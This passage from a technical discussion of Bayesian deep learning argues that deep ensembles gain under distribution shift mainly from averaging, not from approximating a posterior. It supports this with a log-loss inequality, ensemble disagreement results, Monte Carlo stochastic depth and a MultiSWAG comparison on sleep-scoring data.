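The alternative explanation is that averaging several good networks helps whether or not they represent a posterior. If M networks give the correct label probabilities p₁ to p_M, then

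−log((p₁ + … + p_M)/M) ≤ (−log p₁ − … − log p_M)/M

When the predictions of several networks are averaged, the log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the individual losses. If two networks assign the correct label probabilities of 90% and 10%, their average loss is 1.20, while the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.69. This benefit doesn't depend on a prior, and it tends to be larger when the networks disagree more. In the experiments of Zamyatin and colleagues, disagreement within the deep ensemble rose from 0.037 on clean images to 0.176 on corrupted ones, and its advantage in log loss over a single network rose from 0.09 to 0.86. One would therefore expect larger gains under shift from averaging alone.

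Hofman and colleagues found something similar when they used each method to choose which CIFAR-10 images to label next. Ensembles did well mainly because they were better classifiers. Even with randomly chosen images, ensembles matched a single network that selected images by its uncertainty.

In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) skip randomly chosen blocks of a residual network at prediction time and average the results. They derive this method as approximate variational inference, but acknowledge that the required comparison between its distribution over weights and the prior is ill-posed, and use weight decay instead. In tests of object detection on ordinary and shifted images, the method was slightly better calibrated than Monte Carlo dropout. This is a good reason to use it, but weak evidence about Bayesian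 posteriors, because the method is only loosely connected to Bayes' rule.

The two explanations differ on noisy images. In the earlier linear example, heavy noise in the dead inputs lowered the confidence of the exact Bayesian average but not that of the MAP solution. An ensemble of any size would also stay confident, because every member gives those inputs no weight, so adding members does not bring it closer to the Bayesian answer. Closeness to the posterior therefore cannot explain why ensembles beat HMC on noisy images. Wilson and Izmailov themselves accept that an ensemble can generalise better than the exact Bayesian average when the test data differ somewhat from the training data.

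It is still unclear whether a closer approximation to the posterior helps under the natural shifts in the sleep study. If it does, MultiSWAG should beat a plain ensemble, because it also samples around each network. MultiSWAG had the better average rank in log loss, but the ensemble had the lower average log loss under shift with both kinds of network. David's results on clean CIFAR-100 images are also inconclusive. When he replaced the directions that TRL takes from the curvature of the loss with random ones, calibration got worse but log loss improved slightly. Running HMC on a small sleep-scoring network would test more directly whether a closer approximation helps or hurts when the recordings come from another laboratory.
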